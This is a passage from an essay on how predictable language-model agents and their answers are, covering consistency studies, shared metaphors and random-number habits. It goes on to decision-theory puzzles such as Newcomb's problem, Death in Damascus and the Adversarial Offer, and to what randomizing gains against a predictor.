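Llama used four or more sequences on 52% of the 200 questions, and its most common answer was still right on nearly three quarters of those questions. An agent can also be predictable and wrong. On 5.5–10% of the questions, depending on the model, it used no more than two sequences and its most common answer was marked wrong. Some of these answers were correct but worded differently from the answer key. Still, a predictor who assumed an agent always does the right thing would do badly on such questions, but one who had seen a few earlier runs could do well.

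### Newer models and different tasks

The models that Yagubyan and Mehta tested are no longer current. Yagubyan used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, smaller versions of both, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or 2025. Mehta used a Llama model from 2024 and three models from the second half of 2025. Ma and colleagues tested three models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, although none is among the largest of its generation. Each model attempted 502 tasks ten times, with the tasks divided among the simulated house, a set of everyday apps and an online shop.

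The newer models still varied, but less on tasks where they succeeded more often. The rank correlation between consistency and success was 0.80–0.83 in the house, 0.57–0.74 in the apps and 0.25–0.40 in the shop. In the shop, agents sometimes behaved in much the same way in all ten runs and failed every time. Most shopping runs follow the same steps of searching, opening a product, selecting options and buying, so they can look alike even when the agent buys the wrong thing.

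Variation in arguments can be harmful, depending on what the arguments control. In the house, 41–60% of all steps used the command "go to", whose argument is the destination. Ma and colleagues predicted success there better when they included arguments in the comparison. In the apps, where the agents used 173–227 different commands, they predicted it slightly better without arguments.

Counting distinct sequences, as Mehta did, predicted success little better than chance in the apps, where the average run took 16 to 28 steps. Over that many steps, nearly every run probably has its own sequence whether it succeeds or fails, because the alternatives at each step multiply. The same multiplication produced 3.5 billion near-optimal sequences in the twenty-step task.

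An agent that behaves consistently across attempts at one task may still behave differently on another. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analyzed 9,191 attempts by six older agents to fix software. They scored how similar the attempts were on the features that best predicted success, such as the number of steps and errors. An agent running on the largest Llama model scored 0.35 across repeated attempts at one task but only 0.07 across all its attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. The Llama agents ran on shared control software, which may explain some of their difference from Claude. When the raw features were compared instead, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, so the size of the difference between agents depends heavily on the measure.

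### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Many requests have a practically unlimited range of good answers, so how well a model's answer can be predicted depends on how much answers vary in practice. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, using a temperature of 1. A program then rated how similar each pair of responses was in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

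When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social-media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which have similarity scores of only 0.1–0.2, as a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two relevant answers to the same request will score much higher. From the original responses, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study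 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains, but the scores exaggerate it. Neither team had a matching set of human answers, which might also resemble one another, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

Counting the ideas themselves is more useful to a predictor. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%. Some responses offered several metaphors, but among the 617 that gave just one, 85.1% used a river. In the responses of 43 older models from the original study, the figure was 90.2%. Someone predicting the metaphor of a model they had never used could therefore guess "a river" and expect to be right more than four times in five.

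Time, though, was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for about 39% of responses. When the researchers told the models to avoid clichés or to steer away from what most models would write, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

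### Random numbers and coin flips

A request for a random number comes close to a perfect tie, since no number is a better answer than another. Coronado-Blázquez (2025) nevertheless found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?* that GPT-4o-mini favored 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. These matched the known favorites of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. Raising the temperature did not remove the pattern, and the models still avoided certain numbers. People similarly choose seven far more often than one time in ten when asked for a random digit.

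In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models to simulate single coin flips and sequences of 20, and compared the results with a fair coin and with earlier data from people. The models showed several common human biases, often more strongly than people do. They favored one side on the first flip, switched between heads and tails too often and avoided long runs. A fair coin produces a run of at least four in 77% of 20-flip sequences, so a model that avoids such runs can be distinguished from a fair coin. If a sequence switches sides 60% of the time, a predictor can be right 60% of the time by always naming the opposite of the last flip.

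Higher temperatures weakened some of these patterns but did not eliminate them. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched text collections and examined the models' internal activity, and found that neither memorized sequences nor how software splits text into tokens could fully explain the excessive switching.

### Why an open choice can be predictable

These results are compatible because having many acceptable answers does not make them equally likely. A developer first trains a language model to predict a large body of text, then adjusts it so that it gives answers people approve of. A common form of the adjustment rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities, written p₀. If r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

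p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the river metaphor starts out three times as likely as the thief metaphor. If the two earn equal rewards, the river stays three times as likely, so the original text determines which is more common. If the river's reward is higher by 0.1 and β is 0.05, it becomes about 22 times as likely. A small difference in reward can thus turn a moderate habit into a strong one. *Instruction tuning*, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests, seems to have this effect on numbers. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), it both creates and strengthens number-picking habits.

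The rewards may also differ between answers that people like equally. Developers often score answers during training with a reward model, a program trained to imitate human ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely among responses of similar quality. Some decline in agreement is inevitable when the differences in quality are small. But training on these scores will still favor one of two equally good answers, and may do so consistently.

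Models trained on overlapping text will start with similar values of p₀, which could explain why models from different companies share favorites. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote, but they did not test either explanation. Models still make some arbitrary choices differently. In the cat-and-dog game, for example, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 assigned opposite meanings to the same light.

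How predictable a model is also depends on how precise the forecast has to be. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a model will compare time to a river and still have almost no chance of guessing the whole sentence. Someone who can run the same model many times can estimate the probability of each idea directly. If the model isn't available, running several others is a reasonable substitute when predicting popular metaphors, but two models that both compare time to a river may still give a light different meanings.

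## Randomizing against a Newcomb predictor

In most of the cases so far, the forecast made no difference to the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast determines how much money the agent can win, so the agent may gain or lose by making itself hard to predict.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the choice, a predictor with an excellent record examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this, and nobody can change the contents now.

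The case for taking one box starts from average payoffs. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) calculate in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that if the predictor is right 90% of the time about each kind of player, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. With accuracy R, the averages are R × $1,000,000 and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers do better whenever R is above 0.5005. Evidential decision theory values an act by the results you would expect on learning that you had done it, so it favours one box even if the predictor is barely better than chance.

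The case for taking both boxes is that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory values an act only by what it causes. Nozick compared the chooser to a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a fatal inherited disease that comes with a taste for scholarship. Giving up an academic career would be evidence that his father was the other man, but it would not change who his father is.

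Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 17 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that no such predictor could exist, and five suggested ways to cheat.

### Nozick's rule for randomizers

In an endnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomize consciously, for example by tossing a coin. He repeated the rule in Gardner's column in 1974.

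Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls the rule against randomizing an unmotivated restriction. He compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. People often randomize in games, so it seems odd to forbid it here. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* objects that the rule violates "algorithm-independence", since it makes the payoff depend on how the agent decides and not just on which boxes it takes.

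If nobody can foresee how a coin will land, Newcomb's problem has to specify what the predictor does when someone uses one to decide. A predictor that pays the million only when it is confident of one-boxing would also have a reason to withhold it from a coin-tosser. But that reason doesn't justify Nozick's rule, which arbitrarily treats an agent who will take one box with probability 99.99% the same as one who will almost certainly take both.

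It is also unclear whom the rule covers. Neal imagines someone who will take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The person doesn't know the answer before doing the sum, so the method seems random to them, but a predictor with the phone number can work it out in advance.

### Four ways to respond

Suppose that the agent settles on a probability p of taking one box before the predictor examines it, and then lets a random device decide. The predictor learns p. It could follow any of these rules:

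- **Rule (a):** Leave the box empty for any randomizer, as Nozick proposed. The agent averages (1 − p) × $1,000.
- **Rule (b):** Fill the box if one-boxing is likelier than two-boxing. For p above one half, the agent averages $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.
- **Rule (c):** Fill the box with probability p, using a separate random draw. The agent averages p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.
- **Rule (d):** Foresee what the agent's device will produce, and fill the box only if the result will be one-boxing. The average is the same as under (c).

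| Probability of one-boxing | Rule (a) | Rule (b) | Rules (c) and (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | $10 | $1,000,010 | $990,010 |
| 0.75 | $250 | $1,000,250 | $750,250 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 or $1,000,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.25 | $750 | $750 | $250,750 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under rule (b), the result at exactly one half depends on the predictor's own tie-breaking rule.

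Only rule (b) makes randomizing pay better than certain one-boxing. Under (c) and (d), each percentage point of probability moved from one-boxing to two-boxing gains the agent an average of $10 from the transparent box and loses it $10,000 from the opaque one. Under (a), even a small chance of two-boxing costs the whole million. Under (b), the predictor considers only which act is likelier, so it fills the opaque box at p = 0.51 just as it does at p = 1. The agent can therefore take the extra $1,000 almost half the time, and its average payoff approaches $1,000,500 as p falls toward one half. If the predictor leaves the box empty in a tie, no p is best, because for any p above one half, a value closer to one half pays more.

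Rule (b) is still the natural choice for a predictor whose only goal is accuracy, since predicting the more likely act gives the highest possible accuracy against a hidden random draw. The agent exploits this rule by randomizing enough to make the prediction less accurate, but not enough to change it.

The extra $500 is only 0.05% of the million, so under rule (b) all values of p above one half are nearly tied. A forecaster who knows that the agent's average payoff is within 0.05% of the best can conclude that the agent will probably one-box, but can't tell whether it does so 51% of the time or always. Randomizing can matter far more in problems such as Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer, where the agent does worse when someone predicts it correctly.

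Rule (c) comes from Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, who uses it to show that a coin does not avoid the paradox. The agent's draw and the predictor's are independent, so there are four possible outcomes, and the average payoff is

1,000,000 p² + 1,001,000 p(1 − p) + 0 × p(1 − p) + 1,000 (1 − p)²

which simplifies to the formula for rule (c). With a fair coin, the agent is equally likely to get $1,000,000, $1,001,000, nothing or $1,000. Under rule (d), which Arbital suggests, a fair coin gives either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the predictor is always right. Under (c), it is right only half the time. As Neal points out, rule (c) preserves the original dispute, because evidential decision theory favours p = 1 and causal decision theory favours p = 0. A causal reasoner who starts deliberating after the predictor has left would two-box under the other rules too, because p can no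 longer affect the contents.

The rule may follow from how the predictor works. A predictor that simulates the agent once, with a separate random draw inside the simulation, sees one-boxing with probability p, so it follows rule (c). If it runs many simulations and goes with the majority, it comes close to rule (b). Neal shows that an agent facing several somewhat unreliable simulations may do best by randomizing. In a simplified case where the simulations differ only in their random draws, an agent facing three of them should two-box about once in 6,000 times, gaining an average of 8 cents over always one-boxing. Against 101 simulations, it should two-box about 30% of the time and gains about $287. With more simulations, the predictor can identify the more likely act more reliably, but it also becomes easier to exploit.

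### The "Cheating Omega" post

*Cheating Omega*, a post on LessWrong, presents this strategy as a way to beat Newcomb's problem. Its narrator faces Omega, a superintelligence that has never made a wrong prediction, and commits to flipping two quantum coins and two-boxing only if both land tails. The narrator argues that because one-boxing now has a 75% chance, Omega must predict it as the more likely choice and fill the box, for an average payoff of $1,000,250. The argument assumes rule (b).

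The narrator finds that the gain doesn't depend on Omega's reliability. If Omega deliberately reverses 1% of its predictions, the two-coin strategy averages $990,250, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing. But this Omega is 99% accurate only at naming the likelier act, and it correctly predicts what the narrator actually does 74.5% of the time.

One reply pointed out that Nozick's endnote had anticipated the trick. Others proposed different rules:

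- **A threshold.** Omega could fill the box only for an agent that is certain to one-box. Another commenter objected that nobody could meet this condition, since anyone might die before choosing, so the proposal became a probability above 99.95%. Randomizing still pays under that rule, but the gain is less than 50 cents.
- **A proportional payoff.** Omega could remove a share of the million equal to the probability of two-boxing. The agent then averages the same as under rule (c) and does best by one-boxing. The objection was that Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty. That objection does not apply to rule (c) itself, which gives the same average by filling the box at random.
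- **Entanglement.** Omega could link the contents to the quantum coins, so that the million is there only if at least one coin lands heads. This would achieve the result of rule (d). A reply objected that Omega would then be changing the contents after the choice, which turns the problem into a simple exchange.

Another critic argued that Omega can foresee dice by definition, so a version in which it can't is a different problem. The post's defender replied that the post explicitly assumed an unpredictable device. The post shows that randomizing with such a device beats one-boxing with certainty under rule (b), but it does not find a better strategy for the problem as Nozick stated it.

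To defend itself, Omega could punish randomizers by predicting two-boxing too often, but its record would suffer, and later players might then doubt its skill. It could also refuse to play with anyone it can't predict, which would give people who want the million a reason to be predictable.

### Whether the predictor can stay accurate

If every player chose by flipping a fair coin whose result nobody could foresee, the predictor would be right only half the time on average. This contradicts the assumption that the predictor is 90% accurate. The argument is weaker when only one player randomizes, because the predictor's record comes from other people.

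In Arbital's example, the predictor has been right 67 times out of 67. If all those players had used the two-coin strategy, a predictor that always predicted the more likely act would have had about a 1 in 235 million chance of being right every time. So either few of them randomized like this, or the predictor foresaw the results. The next player, who brings a quantum device, cannot tell from the record alone which of the four rules the predictor will follow.

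Neal shows that a predictor can look accurate even if every player randomizes. In his example, half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart and predicts the more likely choice for each. It is right 80% of the time, both among the players who take one box and among those who take both. To an outside observer, this looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with 80% accuracy.

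A player who has settled on a probability of 0.8, however, can work out that the million is in the box, and that the forecast will be right if the device selects one box and wrong if it selects both. Taking one box then provides no further evidence about the million, so the evidential argument for following the device no longer holds. Neal considers relaxing the problem's conditions to require 80% reliability only in the player's view before the draw, not for each act separately.

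### Wolpert and Benford's two games

A more general argument about consistency comes from Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*. They claim that the story describes two different games. Each can be drawn as a Bayes net, a diagram showing which probabilities depend on which. Let y be the act and g the forecast. There are two ways to break down their joint probability:

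P(y, g) = P(y) P(g | y)

P(y, g) = P(g) P(y | g)

The one-boxer, called Fearful, uses the first equation. The predictor controls P(g | y), the probability of each forecast given the act, and the player controls only P(y). If forecasts nearly always match acts, the player should take one box. The two-boxer, called Realist, uses the second equation. The predictor controls P(g), and the player chooses an act with probabilities that don't depend on the forecast, so taking both boxes is best.

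The two games are incompatible if the player randomizes. Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate about each act, and the player takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast. The predictor must then forecast one-boxing in 90% of the cases where the player takes one box and in 10% of the cases where the player takes both. But the act is independent of the forecast, so those percentages must be equal. The same contradiction arises for any accuracy above one half, unless the player always does the same thing. Wolpert and Benford therefore call the assumption of perfect prediction a red herring, and conclude that the question has no answer until someone specifies which game the player is in.

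*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) describes the disagreement similarly. One-boxers assume that the forecast would have been different if the player had chosen differently, while two-boxers assume that it would have stayed the same.

Neal rejects the claim that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified. He thinks a game in which the act and the forecast are independent leaves out the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. He adds that a two-boxer can accept that acts and forecasts are correlated and deny only that the act causes the forecast. If so, the two-boxer doesn't have to be Wolpert and Benford's Realist, and their theorem doesn't resolve the original dispute.

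The theorem does apply to an agent with an unpredictable device. Once p is fixed, the agent's act is independent of the forecast, so the predictor's accuracy when the agent takes one box and its accuracy when the agent takes both must sum to 100%. Rule (a) gives 0% and 100%, rule (b) gives 100% and 0% when p is above one half, and rule (c) gives p and 1 − p. Only rule (d) can be highly accurate for both acts, and it requires a device whose results the predictor can foresee.

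### Predicting only the category of the act

The predictor needs to forecast only whether the agent will take one box or two. An agent that takes just the opaque box gets the same payoff whichever hand it uses and however long it thinks first, so these ways of one-boxing are tied. Choosing among them at random does not change the probability of one-boxing, which is the sum of their probabilities.

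A predictor may therefore need very little information about the agent. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) imagine a game-show oracle, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time and asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor might reach 80% accuracy using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. None of this information would help predict which hand someone uses.

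These clues can also spoil the problem if the agent knows them. Neal points out that Cassandra's contestant knows what she was asked and how philosophy students tend to choose, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. The player who settled on a probability of 0.8 could similarly work out that the box was full.

An agent's choice is harder to predict when one-boxing and two-boxing are nearly tied. On the evidential argument, they tie when the predictor's accuracy is 50.05%, and one-boxing is ahead by $799,000 at 90% accuracy. On the causal argument, two-boxing is always ahead by $1,000, which is less than 0.1% of the total if the million is there. A causal reasoner who ignores differences that small could take either option, so a predictor who knows only which theory the agent accepts could still be wrong.

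An agent might also give weight to both arguments. Nozick eventually came to this view himself, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and thought that the amounts of money could tip the choice. One simple way to combine the arguments is to take a weighted average of the two theories' values. If w is the weight on the evidential theory and K is the amount in the transparent box, one-boxing is ahead by

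w (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − K

With equal weights and 90% accuracy, one-boxing is ahead by $399,000 when K is $1,000. Raising K to $400,000 produces an exact tie. To predict even the category, the predictor would then have to know not only the agent's values and theory of choice but also how it picks, which, as Neal notes, may depend on some unconscious bias.

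## Agents that do worse when predicted

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is going to take one box gains from a correct forecast. In other problems the predictor uses the forecast against the agent, which can then do worse even when its options are tied. If two options are equally good until someone learns which one the agent will take, an opponent who knows the agent's tie-breaking rule can predict the choice and exploit it.

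### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) introduced the standard example into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, because he knows that their appointment is in Aleppo, but tells the man only that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day.

Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death's appointment book works. A person dies only if the book names the city where that person will be. Death made the man's entry earlier, based on a very reliable prediction of where he would be, and cannot change it now.

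Suppose the man values his life at $1,000 and can reach either city for free. Let q be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Causal decision theory, which rates acts only by their effects, gives staying in Damascus a value of $1,000 × (1 − q) and going to Aleppo a value of $1,000 × q. But q depends on what the man expects to do. If he is sure he will stay, q is close to 1, so Aleppo looks better. Once he settles on Aleppo, q is close to 0, so Damascus looks better and he has reason to change his mind again.

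### An equilibrium that leaves a tie

Some causal decision theorists reply that the man has stopped deliberating too early. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, illustrate their proposal with an agent who must pay $1 to reach Aleppo and faces a Death who never errs. She starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 to her and fleeing $899, so she becomes more inclined to flee. That makes it likelier that Death is in Aleppo, so she recalculates. If she adjusts gradually, she stops when the two cities are equally good:

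1,000 (1 − q) = 1,000 q − 1

At that point q is 0.5005, she is 50.05% confident that she will stay, and each city is worth $499.50.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both defend versions of this idea, which builds on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. In *No Regrets* (2007), Arntzenius starts from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He and Joyce disagree about what the equilibrium implies for her choice. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce thinks she may go to either city, while Arntzenius thinks the theory settles only what she should believe. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Plommer argues that Arntzenius's approach relies on a mistaken calculation of expected utility in many related cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's approach.

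Either way, deliberation ends in an exact tie, but the agent still has to be somewhere tomorrow. *Dicing with death*, a post on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, quotes William Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Something other than her reasons has to break the tie, as when a shopper picks a can of soup. Schwarz later wondered whether the equilibrium is a state that some chance mechanism has to resolve, or only describes her beliefs about what she will do.

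The difference matters because Death may be able to predict the mechanism. Levinstein and Soares let the agent toss a mental coin that looks random to her but that Death can predict. She goes to Aleppo just under half the time and dies wherever she goes. She expected either city to be worth $499.50, but she loses about 50 cents on average, the cost of her trips to Aleppo.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

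In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells the use of a truly random coin. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy it, but not how it will land. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the coin costs $1 and travel to either city is free. The agent is certain to die without the coin, but with it she survives half the time and has an expected payoff of $499.

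A causal reasoner won't pay to toss the coin. Lu reproduces the derivation in *On Dicing with Death*. Whatever q is, the values of the two cities add up to $1,000, so the better one is worth at least $500. Tossing the coin is worth half the total minus the $1 fee, or $499. Even with a smaller fee, the toss would be worth less than the better city. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

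Lu replies that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can predict so well but cannot foresee the coin. Lu considers several explanations, doubts that the intuition in favour of buying holds up under these explanations, and suggests that causal decision theorists can accept the counterintuitive verdict.

Schwarz points out that Ahmed assumes Death can predict whatever breaks the agent's internal tie, but not the coin. There are three other possibilities. With a $1,000 life and a $1 fee, his comparison of the two theories looks like this:

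| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner's average | Evidential reasoner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the internal tie-breaker nor the coin | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only the internal tie-breaker | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The causal reasoner stays undecided and lets her internal tie-breaker choose. If Death can't predict the tie-breaker's choice, she already has the equivalent of a free random coin. Only the third row of the table counts against her.

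Schwarz also doubts that causal decision theory recommends indecision in that row. An undecided agent who knows that Death can predict her tie-breaker expects to die, so firmly choosing either city looks better to her than remaining undecided. But choosing a city is unstable for the original reason. Buying the coin is also unstable, because if she is sure she will toss it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo saves the fee. Schwarz finds it a little awkward that every option is unstable, including indecision, but he thinks this weakens Ahmed's argument, since showing that both cities are bad choices doesn't make the coin a rational one. He suggests that the theory may recommend nothing here, or may need an extra rule for ranking unstable options. Buying the coin would rank highest by the measure he considers.

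Levinstein and Soares prefer to replace the theory with functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different result. Death's entry depends on that procedure, even though her present act doesn't cause the entry. She therefore buys the coin when Death can't predict how it will land. When Death can predict every device and going to Aleppo costs $1, she stays in Damascus, because she will die either way and staying saves her the dollar.

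Their "Death on Olympus" removes the coin. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, either Damascus or Aleppo would be better for her than Olympus, so a causal reasoner never climbs. She dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. A functional or evidential reasoner climbs, dies as predicted and gets $500.

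Functional decision theory also has gaps. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that it needs an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give, and of when two procedures are similar enough to be treated as one. Schwarz rejects the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, after refereeing another paper on it.

### The Adversarial Offer

The same structure can be used to take money from people. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which a buyer may purchase one or none. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and for now the buyer has no random device whose output she can't predict.

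Any box he buys contains money only if she predicted wrongly. Her average gain from a sale is therefore

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

An evidential reasoner sees this and buys nothing. A causal reasoner treats the contents as fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a 50% chance or better of containing $3. Buying that box is worth at least

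0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys it, then realizes that it is probably the box she expected him to take and that it is worth only 75 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers, but he can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

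The seller can still profit if she is right only 55% of the time instead of 75%, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects one box to be worth at least 5 cents more than its price, and the seller gains 5.5 cents per sale on average.

### What randomizing does to the offer

If the buyer picks a box by flipping a fair coin whose result the seller can't predict, he finds $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. With $3 in the boxes, he can profit even if the coin is somewhat biased. If he takes the first box 60% of the time, the seller can be right 60% of the time, but she needs to be right more than two thirds of the time to profit, so he still gains 20 cents on average. A seller who knew about the bias, however, could lower the amount in the boxes to $2.40 and gain 4 cents on average.

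A causal reasoner who has a coin may not use it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that at least one box always seems as good to him as flipping the coin, so he considers flipping it only when the boxes are tied. If he breaks ties alphabetically, the seller can predict his choice and the coin doesn't help him. She may also be able to prevent the tie by adding one cent to the first box.

The seller can also counter randomizing by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss. Any buyer who randomizes then loses his dollar. A causal reasoner who suspects this may buy nothing and so avoid the loss. If she can instead watch him decide and empty the boxes when he reaches for a coin, randomizing causes a loss, so he avoids it. He goes back to choosing a box deliberately and loses 25 cents on average.

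Defenders of causal decision theory can say that no seller could predict a real causal reasoner, but that is hard to maintain for a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. They can also say that the theory was never meant for such cases, but it is best known for its verdict in Newcomb's problem, which is a case of the same kind. A third defence, which applies only to the Monday offer, is that causal reasoners also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay to commit to one box before the prediction and take both afterwards. But the prediction explains that change, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

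Other replies modify the theory:

- **Ratifiability.** An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to a causal reasoner who is certain of taking it. Neither box passes, and neither does declining, because a buyer who is certain to decline should expect money in both boxes. A fair coin between the boxes passes if the seller can't foresee it, but not if she leaves the boxes empty for randomizers.
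- **Choosing a whole plan in advance.** On Monday, "buy nothing on either day" beats paying 20 cents. This stops the certain loss but makes no difference when there is only the Tuesday offer.
- **Assuming the worst.** The buyer can consider several probability distributions, including one in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second box is, and judge each purchase by its worst case. He then declines, though he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

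Solomon's *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* appeals to risk aversion in the Frustrater, a closely related problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a risk-neutral buyer, so this reply doesn't contradict their calculation. A buyer who gives each box an even chance of containing money would refuse to buy only if he would also turn down a fair coin toss that wins $2 or loses $1. Some people would, but the seller could offer better payoffs, as far as her accuracy allowed.

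Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the offer a devastating counterexample to the orthodox theory. Their case is strongest for buyers who know they are predictable. A buyer with a free, unpredictable way of breaking ties can profit from the original offer, but the theory doesn't require him to use it.

### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

A learning agent can run into the same problem without accepting any decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. Rewards can depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action. For example, if other drivers learn that a type of self-driving car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it more often, so caution brings less reward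 than it did when the car was only occasionally cautious.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent explores enough, if its estimates become accurate, and if its policy settles down, then that policy must be ratifiable. This means that each action the agent still takes is among the best available, given that policy. If another action earned more reward, the agent would eventually find out and switch. A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, but it need not be a good one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, although always taking just one would earn twice as much.

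In Death in Damascus, with 10 points for surviving, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. This is also the best policy, averaging 5 points. Whether an agent can learn this policy depends on how the agent explores. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores at random. It always favours one city, so it can't settle on equal probabilities. While it favours Damascus, Death is nearly always there, so its estimate for Damascus falls until it switches to Aleppo, where the same thing happens.

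Over many days such an agent may spend half its time in each city and still be easy to catch. If it chooses the city it currently favours 99% of the time, it averages only about 0.2 points. A predictor who knows the agent's current policy is right 99% of the time, compared with half the time for one who knows only the long-run frequencies.

Softmax agents do better. They choose actions with the temperature formula that language models use to choose tokens, and they gradually lower the temperature. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which an agent that dies in Aleppo still gets 5 points, so the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The agents reliably learned this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

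Even slow cooling doesn't always make an agent settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax agent tends to move away from the only ratifiable policy when it gets close, and proved that the agent never settles. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent, with 1 point for a win and −10 for a loss. The agents kept oscillating, but it is only a conjecture that they must do so forever.

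These results cover simple agents that assign values to actions. An agent that assigned values to whole policies could in principle avoid the problem, because it would compare always taking one box with always taking both. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' work as a motivation for evaluating policies more directly. It implements, for small problems, an agent that judges its options by a worst-case expectation.

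### What an unpredictable tie-breaker is worth

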